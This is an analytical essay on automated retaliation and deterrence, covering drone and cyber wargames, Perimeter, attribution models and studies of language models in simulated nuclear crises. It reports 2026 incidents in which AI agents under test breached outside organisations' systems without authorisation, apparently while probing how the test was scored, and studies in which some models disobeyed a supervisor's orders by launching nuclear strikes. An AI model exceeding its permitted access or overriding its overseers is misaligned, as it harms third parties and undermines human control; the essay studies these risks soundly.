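RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves later that year.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that disconnected a Chinese aircraft carrier from a central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with the missile defences on their warships set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

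Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered some casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had gone on.

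RAND found that players chose different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. With the warships' defences set to fully autonomous, no hesitant officer could delay the response to an incoming missile. This was a fairly weak commitment, because missile defences only intercept and the setting did not bind the allies to attack China. China's decision to watch could mean that it missed the signal, or that it understood it and saw no reason to react.

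RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The foundation's account puts more weight on two causes that have little to do with speed. The other side's AI-directed moves were hard to interpret, and players felt little reluctance to attack uncrewed craft. A blockade and a submarine campaign also leave commanders time to confer. Fast software may have made individual engagements worse, but it is a poor explanation for the allies' decision to sink a crewed submarine.

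According to the foundation, RAND considered escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, and much more likely when those roles were reversed. This fits the model of two automatic responses, in which human decisions lengthen the loop time and the loss of a machine provokes a smaller response than the loss of a crew. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the allies spent much of the game reacting, while China chose when to escalate.

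Crewed forces also seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, although RAND found that replacing the former with the latter might not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings can be true, because an ally may believe that a squadron of drones shows as much commitment as one of crewed aircraft, while an adversary finds the drones easier to attack.

### Why de-escalation is hard to read

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. A general reason, in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, is that such signals are often subtle and depend on context, and that even people need years of study to learn what a particular adversary values and fears.

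De-escalation makes this harder because it often means doing less, and a pause can look the same whatever the reason for it, as in the encounter over the strait. To train software to tell the reasons apart, developers would need many examples in which they knew why a commander had paused, and real crises provide very few.

People may misread machines too. China's blockade of one port with one destroyer bewildered the American players. A human admiral might have chosen such a limited step to leave room for compromise. If a program chooses it because it calculates that a small move is efficient, the move carries no political message, though an opponent may imagine one.

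A single game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen. Even if speed caused inadvertent escalation in only 5% of such games, a single game could still show it. There was also no matching game with crewed forces, so we cannot tell which events the machines caused.

### When nobody is aboard

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five, each playing an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a neighbouring American ally. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Their scenarios differed only in what was shot down. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the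 other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group.

The teams that lost a drone still responded. Their plans included moving flights away from the border, condemning Katunia at the United Nations, sending fighters to escort the next drone, and flying a show of force. One of these teams threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again.

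Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern remote-controlled restraint. He argues that it occurs because losing a drone causes less anger and creates less need to weaken the enemy's forces than losing a crew does. The recorded discussions mostly support him. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack, and two wanted to punish it, while no team that lost a drone expressed either wish. However, five of the seven teams, including at least two that had lost only a drone, worried about looking weak. At least two of the three teams that recommended strikes did so despite fearing unwanted escalation.

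Seven games is still a very small sample, although Lin-Greenberg reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. No live opponent responded to the teams' plans, and the players were military planners, who may care less about public opinion than elected leaders do. People piloted both aircraft, and people decided how to respond. The games therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people react to the loss of a machine, but none about how one machine would react to the loss of another.

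### Drone losses in the world

A similar real-life comparison involves Russia and Turkey. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The loss of the jet may have seemed worse partly because it came second, but the difference in response is large.

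On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy drone that Lin-Greenberg prices at $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of airstrikes. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been in the drone. The World (2022), an American news outlet, concludes that the two countries avoided a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That was probably part of the reason. But a president who already wants to avoid war can also cite the empty aircraft to justify restraint, and these two explanations are hard to separate.

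On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the US military, one of them then hit the drone's propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The Pentagon released video from the drone, the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and neither side used force afterwards. The outcome fits the idea of remote-controlled restraint, that states are less likely to escalate over the loss of a drone than over the loss of a crewed aircraft. But the Russian pilots might not have flown so close to an aircraft with people inside.

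The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was much less reassuring. India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next few days both sides used drones on a large scale. India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 of them at 36 locations in one night, while Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. Each side disputed much of what the other claimed. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's military bases with missiles and agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

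This conflict began with crewed aircraft and missiles, so drones did not cause it, but they did not keep it small either. Remote-controlled restraint concerns how a country reacts when it loses a drone. In May 2025, both countries also had to decide how to react to drone attacks, which can kill people on the ground even though the drones carry no crew. Indian officials suggested that many of the Pakistani drones were sent to test air defences and gather intelligence. A defender would have had trouble telling such a probe from the first wave of an attack, even knowing that the drones were small and cheap.

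### Cheap losses and more incidents

Restraint after each incident may not make a conflict less likely if drones also cause more incidents. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they make force seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this, arguing in an earlier draft of his paper, first posted in 2018, that drones increase how often states use force but help limit escalation afterwards.

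The overall risk depends on both effects. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a year, each with a 15% chance of starting a wider clash, for an expected 0.3 clashes a year. If drones reduce the chance to 3% but increase shootdowns to ten a year, the expected number is still 0.3. In this example, drones make the strait safer only if shootdowns rise less than fivefold. Nobody has measured either number well enough to say which effect is larger.

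The 3% may not stay constant either. Lin-Greenberg notes that repeated attacks could bring a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. In RAND's game, China treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets until the allies lost patience and sank a crewed submarine. When a country tolerates a loss, the attacker can conclude that further attacks are safe, and neither side may know how many attacks the victim will accept.

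Automation could also remove this restraint. The planners in Lin-Greenberg's games had half an hour to consider that nobody had died. The South's drone over the strait will fire back within two seconds whether or not the target has a crew, unless its orders distinguish between crewed and uncrewed targets and its sensors can tell them apart. A government that would tolerate the loss of a drone should not program its drones to retaliate for it.

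### Perimeter and the appeal of an automatic threat

Governments sometimes have the opposite problem of convincing a rival that they will retaliate even when it might be irrational. If two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, carrying out a nuclear threat invites annihilation, so the other side may not believe the threat. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve to prevent a crash.

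Automatic retaliation is like throwing your steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. It works only if the other driver sees you do it and still has time to swerve, and if both drivers do it at once, they crash.

The nearest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

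Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the official in the bunker still had to decide. It also addressed a different problem from the driver's. An enemy might have hoped to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders first, and Perimeter made that less likely to work. But Moscow did not announce the system during the Cold War, and a commitment cannot deter anyone who does not know about it.

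Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter fundamentally defensive. They note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American version to deter nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use the same idea offensively, by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear retaliation against anyone who comes to the neighbour's aid.

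### The experiment with British MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this possibility in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans keep control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

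In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version, which stated explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and omitted that statement to make the contrast less stark. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

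| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

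In the 2023 experiment, 20% of respondents who read about the automatic system strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about human control. But 42–47% of respondents still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty commitment to Estonia and to some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

The MPs thought a nuclear attack was equally likely under both systems but were less willing to risk one when a computer was in charge, so perceived credibility did not account for the change in what they supported. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automatic system, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to the public. The effect was modest, equivalent to a net change of about ten of the 117 MPs.

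The experiments also included a vaguer nuclear threat, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, discusses in more detail. Both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the vague one. Some of an automatic threat's power may therefore come from its clarity, and a government can make a clear threat without automating anything. Compared with the vague threat, the automatic one also led members of the public to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending. A government that won a crisis with an automatic threat could therefore face a better-armed rival in the next one.

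### What belief in a threat does not settle

A threat works by making it worse for the target to cross a line than to stay behind it. In the 2023 experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack by 12.3 points and the perceived chance of accidental use without any attack by more than 13 points. Taken at face value, these increases cancel out. Automation made Russia look more dangerous but gave NATO no additional reason to obey, because obeying would not protect anyone from a malfunction.

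The respondents still became more willing to back down. They may have assumed that backing down would end the crisis and that Russia would then switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could itself push the target to give way, which makes sense only if the target assumes something like this. If the system would stay on no matter what NATO did, a higher risk of accidents could even encourage NATO to try to destroy it.

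The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether to believe the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make the claim more believable with a demonstration, a public commitment or a private warning. Each leaves some doubt. For example, engineers can disable a system after a demonstration. The MPs also risked nothing by answering a survey, whereas a prime minister in a crisis would have military advice, allies to consult and a real city to lose. The results are better evidence that automatic threats could tempt a government than that they would work.

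### The price of a believable threat

Suppose the North's leaders would retaliate for an attack only 30% of the time if they could decide afterwards. If they instead give the decision to software that no one can override, the figure rises to 100%, even when the attack was an accident. If the South fires by mistake and immediately says so, the North's leaders may believe the message but have no way to stop the retaliation.

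An override would let the North's leaders call off automated retaliation if they learned that an attack was accidental. But the South might then expect them to use it after a deliberate attack as well, which would revive the doubts about retaliation that automation was supposed to remove.

The North can make the choice less stark by setting its software to return fire when attacked but stop once the South's aircraft have left a marked zone. The South would still expect retaliation, but it would know how to end it. The software would need to recognise where an aircraft is, which is much easier than recognising why it stopped shooting. The South could abuse this rule by leaving the zone only to reload, just as a person or a language model can send a friendly message before attacking. The North would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

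The North's own offers to stop raise a similar problem. A captain who promises to hold fire can order the crew to stop, and a rival can judge the promise by whether the firing stops. If the North's drones, like those sent to Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive a recall order, one may attack after the government has sincerely promised a halt. The South cannot know that the promise was sincere, and it will have less reason to believe the next one.

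## Automated response in cyberspace

In the strait, each drone could at least detect which aircraft had fired at it. On a computer network, the machine that delivers an attack may belong to someone who has no part in it. Investigators can need weeks to find out who ordered it, but an automated defence that hits back has to choose a target long before then.

### Blocking, disruption and retaliation

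Automatic blocking refuses hostile traffic or isolates an infected machine. It happens on the defender's own network, so it resembles interception and has a response ratio close to zero. The defender can usually undo mistakes, such as cutting off a supplier whose traffic looks odd.

Disruption is an attempt to disable the machine the attack is coming from. Retaliation strikes the government presumed to be behind the attack, perhaps by hitting a target that played no part in it. Both do damage outside the defender's network, often in a country whose government can strike back, so unlike blocking, they can start or prolong an exchange of attacks.

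Attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Disruption that correctly disables the machine sending the traffic may therefore still harm a bystander, such as a hospital whose server the attacker has taken over. Retaliation also requires guessing who controlled the server, and a wrong guess means punishing a government that did nothing.

A misdirected reply can also make an exchange grow when it would otherwise have died out. Suppose the North and the South each answer an attack with 80% of its force. The loop gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the exchange dies out. But if the South routes its attack through a third country, the East, the North's reply hits the East instead. If the East answers with 150% of the force it received, the loop gain between the North and the East is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and their exchange grows even though the East did not launch the original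 attack.

### MonsterMind

The best-known plan for an automated cyber counterattack is MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly developing. The public learned of it in August 2014, when Wired published James Bamford's interview with Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets.

According to Snowden, MonsterMind would constantly search network traffic for signs of a foreign attack. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes Bamford as writing that programs for killing malicious software at the point of entry had existed for decades. MonsterMind would add the ability to counterattack with no human involvement.

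The evidence for this is thin. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* says that the report was based on interviews with Snowden and that the NSA declined to discuss specifics. The Moscow Times (2014) adds that he learned of the program during a briefing about an NSA data centre in Utah, which suggests that he had not worked on it. Kim Zetter, also writing for Wired, called the details scant and wrote only that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes (Zetter, 2014). Later retellings were less careful. PBS, for example, told viewers that the government "ran" the program, although Bamford had described it as "in the works". None of these accounts establishes that the NSA finished the program or switched it on.

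Snowden's objection to automatic retaliation applies whether or not such a system was ever built. Someone in China, he said, could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also claimed that NSA hackers accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to break into it in 2012, temporarily crippling the country's internet access. If so, even an operation that people planned and ran against a chosen target did far more damage than they intended.

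### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers, at most one of which can attack. That attacker knows its benefit from attacking, x, measured on a scale where the harm from suffering retaliation is 1. The defender does not know whether anyone attacked, or who did, and has only a signal that represents all its evidence, such as the systems affected and the style of any malicious code.

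The defender may then retaliate against any suspect. It gains y from hitting a guilty one and y − 1, which is a loss, from hitting an innocent one. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile when

βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) > 0, which means β > 1 − y.

With y = 0.25, the defender retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure. A potential attacker may suffer retaliation after a false alarm even if it does nothing, so it attacks when x is larger than the *increase* in its risk of retaliation from attacking.

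Besides raising false alarms, a defender can miss an attack or blame the wrong party. Iran missed Stuxnet, the American-Israeli program that damaged its nuclear centrifuges. For more than a year, Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998, intruders took data from American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. The United States, which was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were actually three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

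The model's main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. In an invented example with no false alarms, 80% of the South's attacks on the North leave evidence pointing to the South and 20% leave evidence pointing to the East, while the reverse holds for the East's attacks. The North retaliates only if it is at least 75% certain who attacked. If the South and East attack equally often, evidence against the South is right 80% of the time, so the North retaliates. If the East then attacks three times as often, the same evidence is right only 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 57% of the time. The North stops retaliating on that evidence, so the South can attack more freely.

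This encouragement is limited because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. As the South attacks more, it becomes more suspect again. If both countries doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game always has exactly one equilibrium.

An attacker can also deliberately make its attack look like another country's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence made its cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. In the model, an attacker gains most by impersonating a country that attacks often and is easy to identify, because evidence against such a country is more believable.

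### When better detection harms

Better detection strengthens deterrence if the newly detected attacks point clearly to the culprit, or if the evidence identifies the attacker as well as it did before. Reducing false alarms always helps. The defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it with too little confidence to retaliate, because unclear evidence makes other suspects look less guilty.

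Baliga and colleagues use a hypothetical case, in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, to show how detecting more attacks can backfire. The table shows how often Iran misses each country's attacks and what the attacks it detects look like.

| Attack | Missed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, before improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, after improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
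| Saudi, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because of the extra Saudi attacks, only about 62% of the attacks that look Israeli are Israeli. Iran stops retaliating for those as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

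Evidence that proves guilt can lead to more attacks, even when there is only one suspect. In another hypothetical example, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities, and the United States sometimes retaliates on imperfect evidence. American analysts then discover a piece of code that proves North Korean guilt but appears in only a quarter of its attacks. When the code is absent, they now consider the other evidence more likely to be a false alarm. The United States therefore retaliates less often on that evidence, and the attack rate rises to 33%.

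These results require attackers to know roughly how good the defender's detection is. They also assume that the defender decides how to respond after each attack, whereas software can commit it to a response beforehand. In the model, a defender that can commit deters every attacker better, but it should not become harsher after every signal. When the evidence is ambiguous, the best rule may be to retaliate less than it would without commitment. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a short policy version by Baliga and colleagues, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and forbearance when it is not.

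A program could follow that advice, but its designers would have to keep it up to date. If the North had programmed its defences to retaliate whenever evidence pointed to the South, they would still do so after the East had tripled its attacks, and 43% of the retaliation would hit the South for attacks by the East.

The model also ends once the defender retaliates. The country that is hit bears the loss and cannot respond, so the defender's loss from a mistaken strike is fixed and the strike never starts a war. This makes the model too favourable to retaliation. For example, in the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but that result is much less reassuring if a country struck by mistake can fire back.

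### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

Rival states have escalated less in cyberspace than these models might suggest. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber incidents between rivals from 2000 to 2014. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) reports that, in their data, rivals tended to respond only to lower-level incidents and usually tried to check the intrusion rather than outdo it. Most of the exchanges that did escalate stayed at low severity, with each response within one step of the original incident. These exchanges stopped after a few rounds, though a long enough series of one-step increases would end in a serious conflict.

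Borghard and Lonergan think the technology explains much of this restraint. Breaking into an important network usually takes a long time, so a state may have no suitable weapon ready when it wants to retaliate. A weapon made for one system may not work on another, and using it reveals a weakness that the victim can repair. The damage is usually too limited to justify a military response. They found only two cases in which a state had answered cyber operations with force, neither against a state that could escalate very far: an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas in 2019.

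Public opinion may also help restrain retaliation. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had the same consequences but used different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical one, even when the cyberattack had killed thousands of people, according to their summary for Good Authority, a political science website. The reason is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper, notes that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. In a separate experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that the public supported retaliation in kind and was willing to go further as damage and casualties increased.

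Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that cyber operations have mostly released pressure in peacetime. A president who wants to respond without killing anyone can order one, as Trump did after Iran shot down the American drone in 2019. But they argue that this depends on both sides wanting to avoid war, and they describe three ways in which it could change:

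- A cyberattack could itself cause a crisis, as societies come to depend more on their networks.
- Frequent crises could make governments use riskier cyberattacks than they would in quieter times.
- When war already seems likely, each side may want to attack first, while its hidden access to the other's networks still works.

The short life of cyber weapons makes the technical argument for restraint less reassuring. In 2019 the head of US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, said that its capabilities rarely lasted six months. This leaves states with fewer weapons at hand in peacetime, but in a crisis it gives a state that has one a reason to use it before an update to the opponent's software disables it.

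Healey and Jervis also read the survey results another way. If Americans would not take a cyberattack very seriously, an enemy may be more tempted to try one. Both readings are plausible, since an attitude that discourages retaliation can also encourage the original attack. Tolerance for lost drones might have the same two effects.

They are less convincing when they treat the growth of cyber forces as escalation. The United States' central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, but staffing measures preparation more than fighting, and dependence on computers also grew in those years. Their better evidence is that states became bolder with old techniques. Intruders spied on both American presidential campaigns in 2008, but in 2016 Russia released stolen emails to influence the election.

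Six years later, the conditions that Healey and Jervis described look closer. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) suggest that cyberspace may have been fairly stable only because the great powers were avoiding direct armed attacks of every kind. Since 2018 the United States has tried to restrain its rivals by constantly disrupting their operations, but Healey and Snyder find no obvious reduction in attacks. They argue that each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous, so a reply that one side sees as equal can look excessive to the other.

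### Does the record apply to machines?

The people who made the decisions behind this record were restrained partly by the technology, which would also limit automated systems, and partly by their own judgement, which those systems might lack. A program can retaliate only where it has access, so without prepared access to important targets its replies would probably be small. But a person may decide that retaliating isn't worth losing a hard-won foothold, whereas software will use the foothold whenever its rule applies. The public's reluctance to retaliate also cannot affect the decision if no politician is making it.

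Delay can prevent retaliation against the wrong country. In the 1998 intrusions, American officials suspected Iraq but had time to find out that they were wrong. A program that retaliated against the presumed sponsor within seconds would have attacked Iraq.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare events when the number of decisions increases. Suppose people had handled 100 serious incidents without any escalating. If the true chance of escalation were 3% per incident, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100), so the record could not confidently rule out a risk that high. At 3%, an automated system that responded to 1,000 incidents a year would cause about 30 escalations annually. The real risk could be far lower, and most incidents the system handled would be trivial, but the human record alone cannot establish either point for software.

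Automation could also preserve some of the old restraint. Designers can limit automated systems to blocking attacks, which doesn't require knowing who sponsored them, and leave any action outside the defended network to people. Waiting for human decisions would then mostly delay retaliation, which is less urgent than stopping the attack.

### AI agents on real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (language models that use computer tools to carry out tasks) reached real systems without authorisation during testing or training. These included systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. None of these cases was retaliation by one state against another.

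The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, during a test of cyber skills at the AI company OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

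Other discoveries took longer to become public. On 30 July, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

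Governments responded with inquiries and voluntary measures. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By then, the United States and China had also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack.

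These cases are good evidence about attribution, though a poor guide to how two military systems would interact. Even the company running the agents needed a week after the attack ended to connect the attack to them. An automatic response system would have had to select a target for its counterattack without that information.

They also fall outside the deterrence model, in which an attacker compares its gain with the risk of retaliation. No government had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so threatening governments could not have deterred it. If such an agent broke into a foreign ministry that retaliated automatically against the presumed sponsor, the strike would hit a state that might not yet know about the break-in.

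## How language models behave in simulated crises

A government that doesn't let software fire weapons may still ask it for advice. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises, sometimes as advisers that recommend a move and sometimes as the leaders of countries. The model reads a briefing, writes out its reasons and picks an option such as sanctions, an air strike or a nuclear attack. These studies don't test weapon software, which in the South's drone over the strait classifies objects and follows a rule. Their results are evidence about how AI might influence leaders' decisions, but only weak evidence about how two autonomous weapons would exchange fire.

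### The first studies

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each model played all eight countries in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a summary by the Stanford HAI institute, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

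Max Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne, a professor of strategy in London, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 later models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

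### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne's February 2026 study is the most detailed so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention (the signal) and privately chose an action, which did not have to match it. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each option but not the number Payne used to rank it. The side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game.

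Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a warning, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would push the action one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the resulting action.

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at that point would win. The wins in this table exclude games that a model played against itself.

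| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

### What the 95% figures count

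In 95% of the games in Payne's study, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as warnings or alerts. King's College London uses this figure in its announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, which counts a game if either side reached that level. The rates for individual models are lower, at 64–86%, because in some games only one side reached it. Many people know the study through headlines such as Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), but neither 95% figure means that.

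The rate per action is much lower still, at most about 11%. Payne counts 28 actions at or above the level of tactical use that were followed by another turn, so the opponent's response could be observed. Even if both sides had also reached that level in the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 actions.

The rates for tactical use may also overstate how often the models chose to strike. They include every action ranked above a tactical strike, two of which are threats against cities, and they count each action as it stood after any accident. GPT-5.2's 14% for all-out war, for example, comes from two games in which it had chosen a less severe action. In one, it chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident escalated it by one step. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated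 them by three steps. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive.

### Threats, concessions and accidents

After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. For actions at or above tactical nuclear use, Payne gives the rate as 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. However, an opponent that did not de-escalate may have stayed at the same level. To find out whether nuclear threats made matters worse, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions.

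Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of these eight options. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but his rules explain at least part of it. The less escalatory side usually lost territory, so a concession brought defeat closer. The briefings also described the consequences of retreat, such as the loss of allies or the end of the regime. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could leave both better off.

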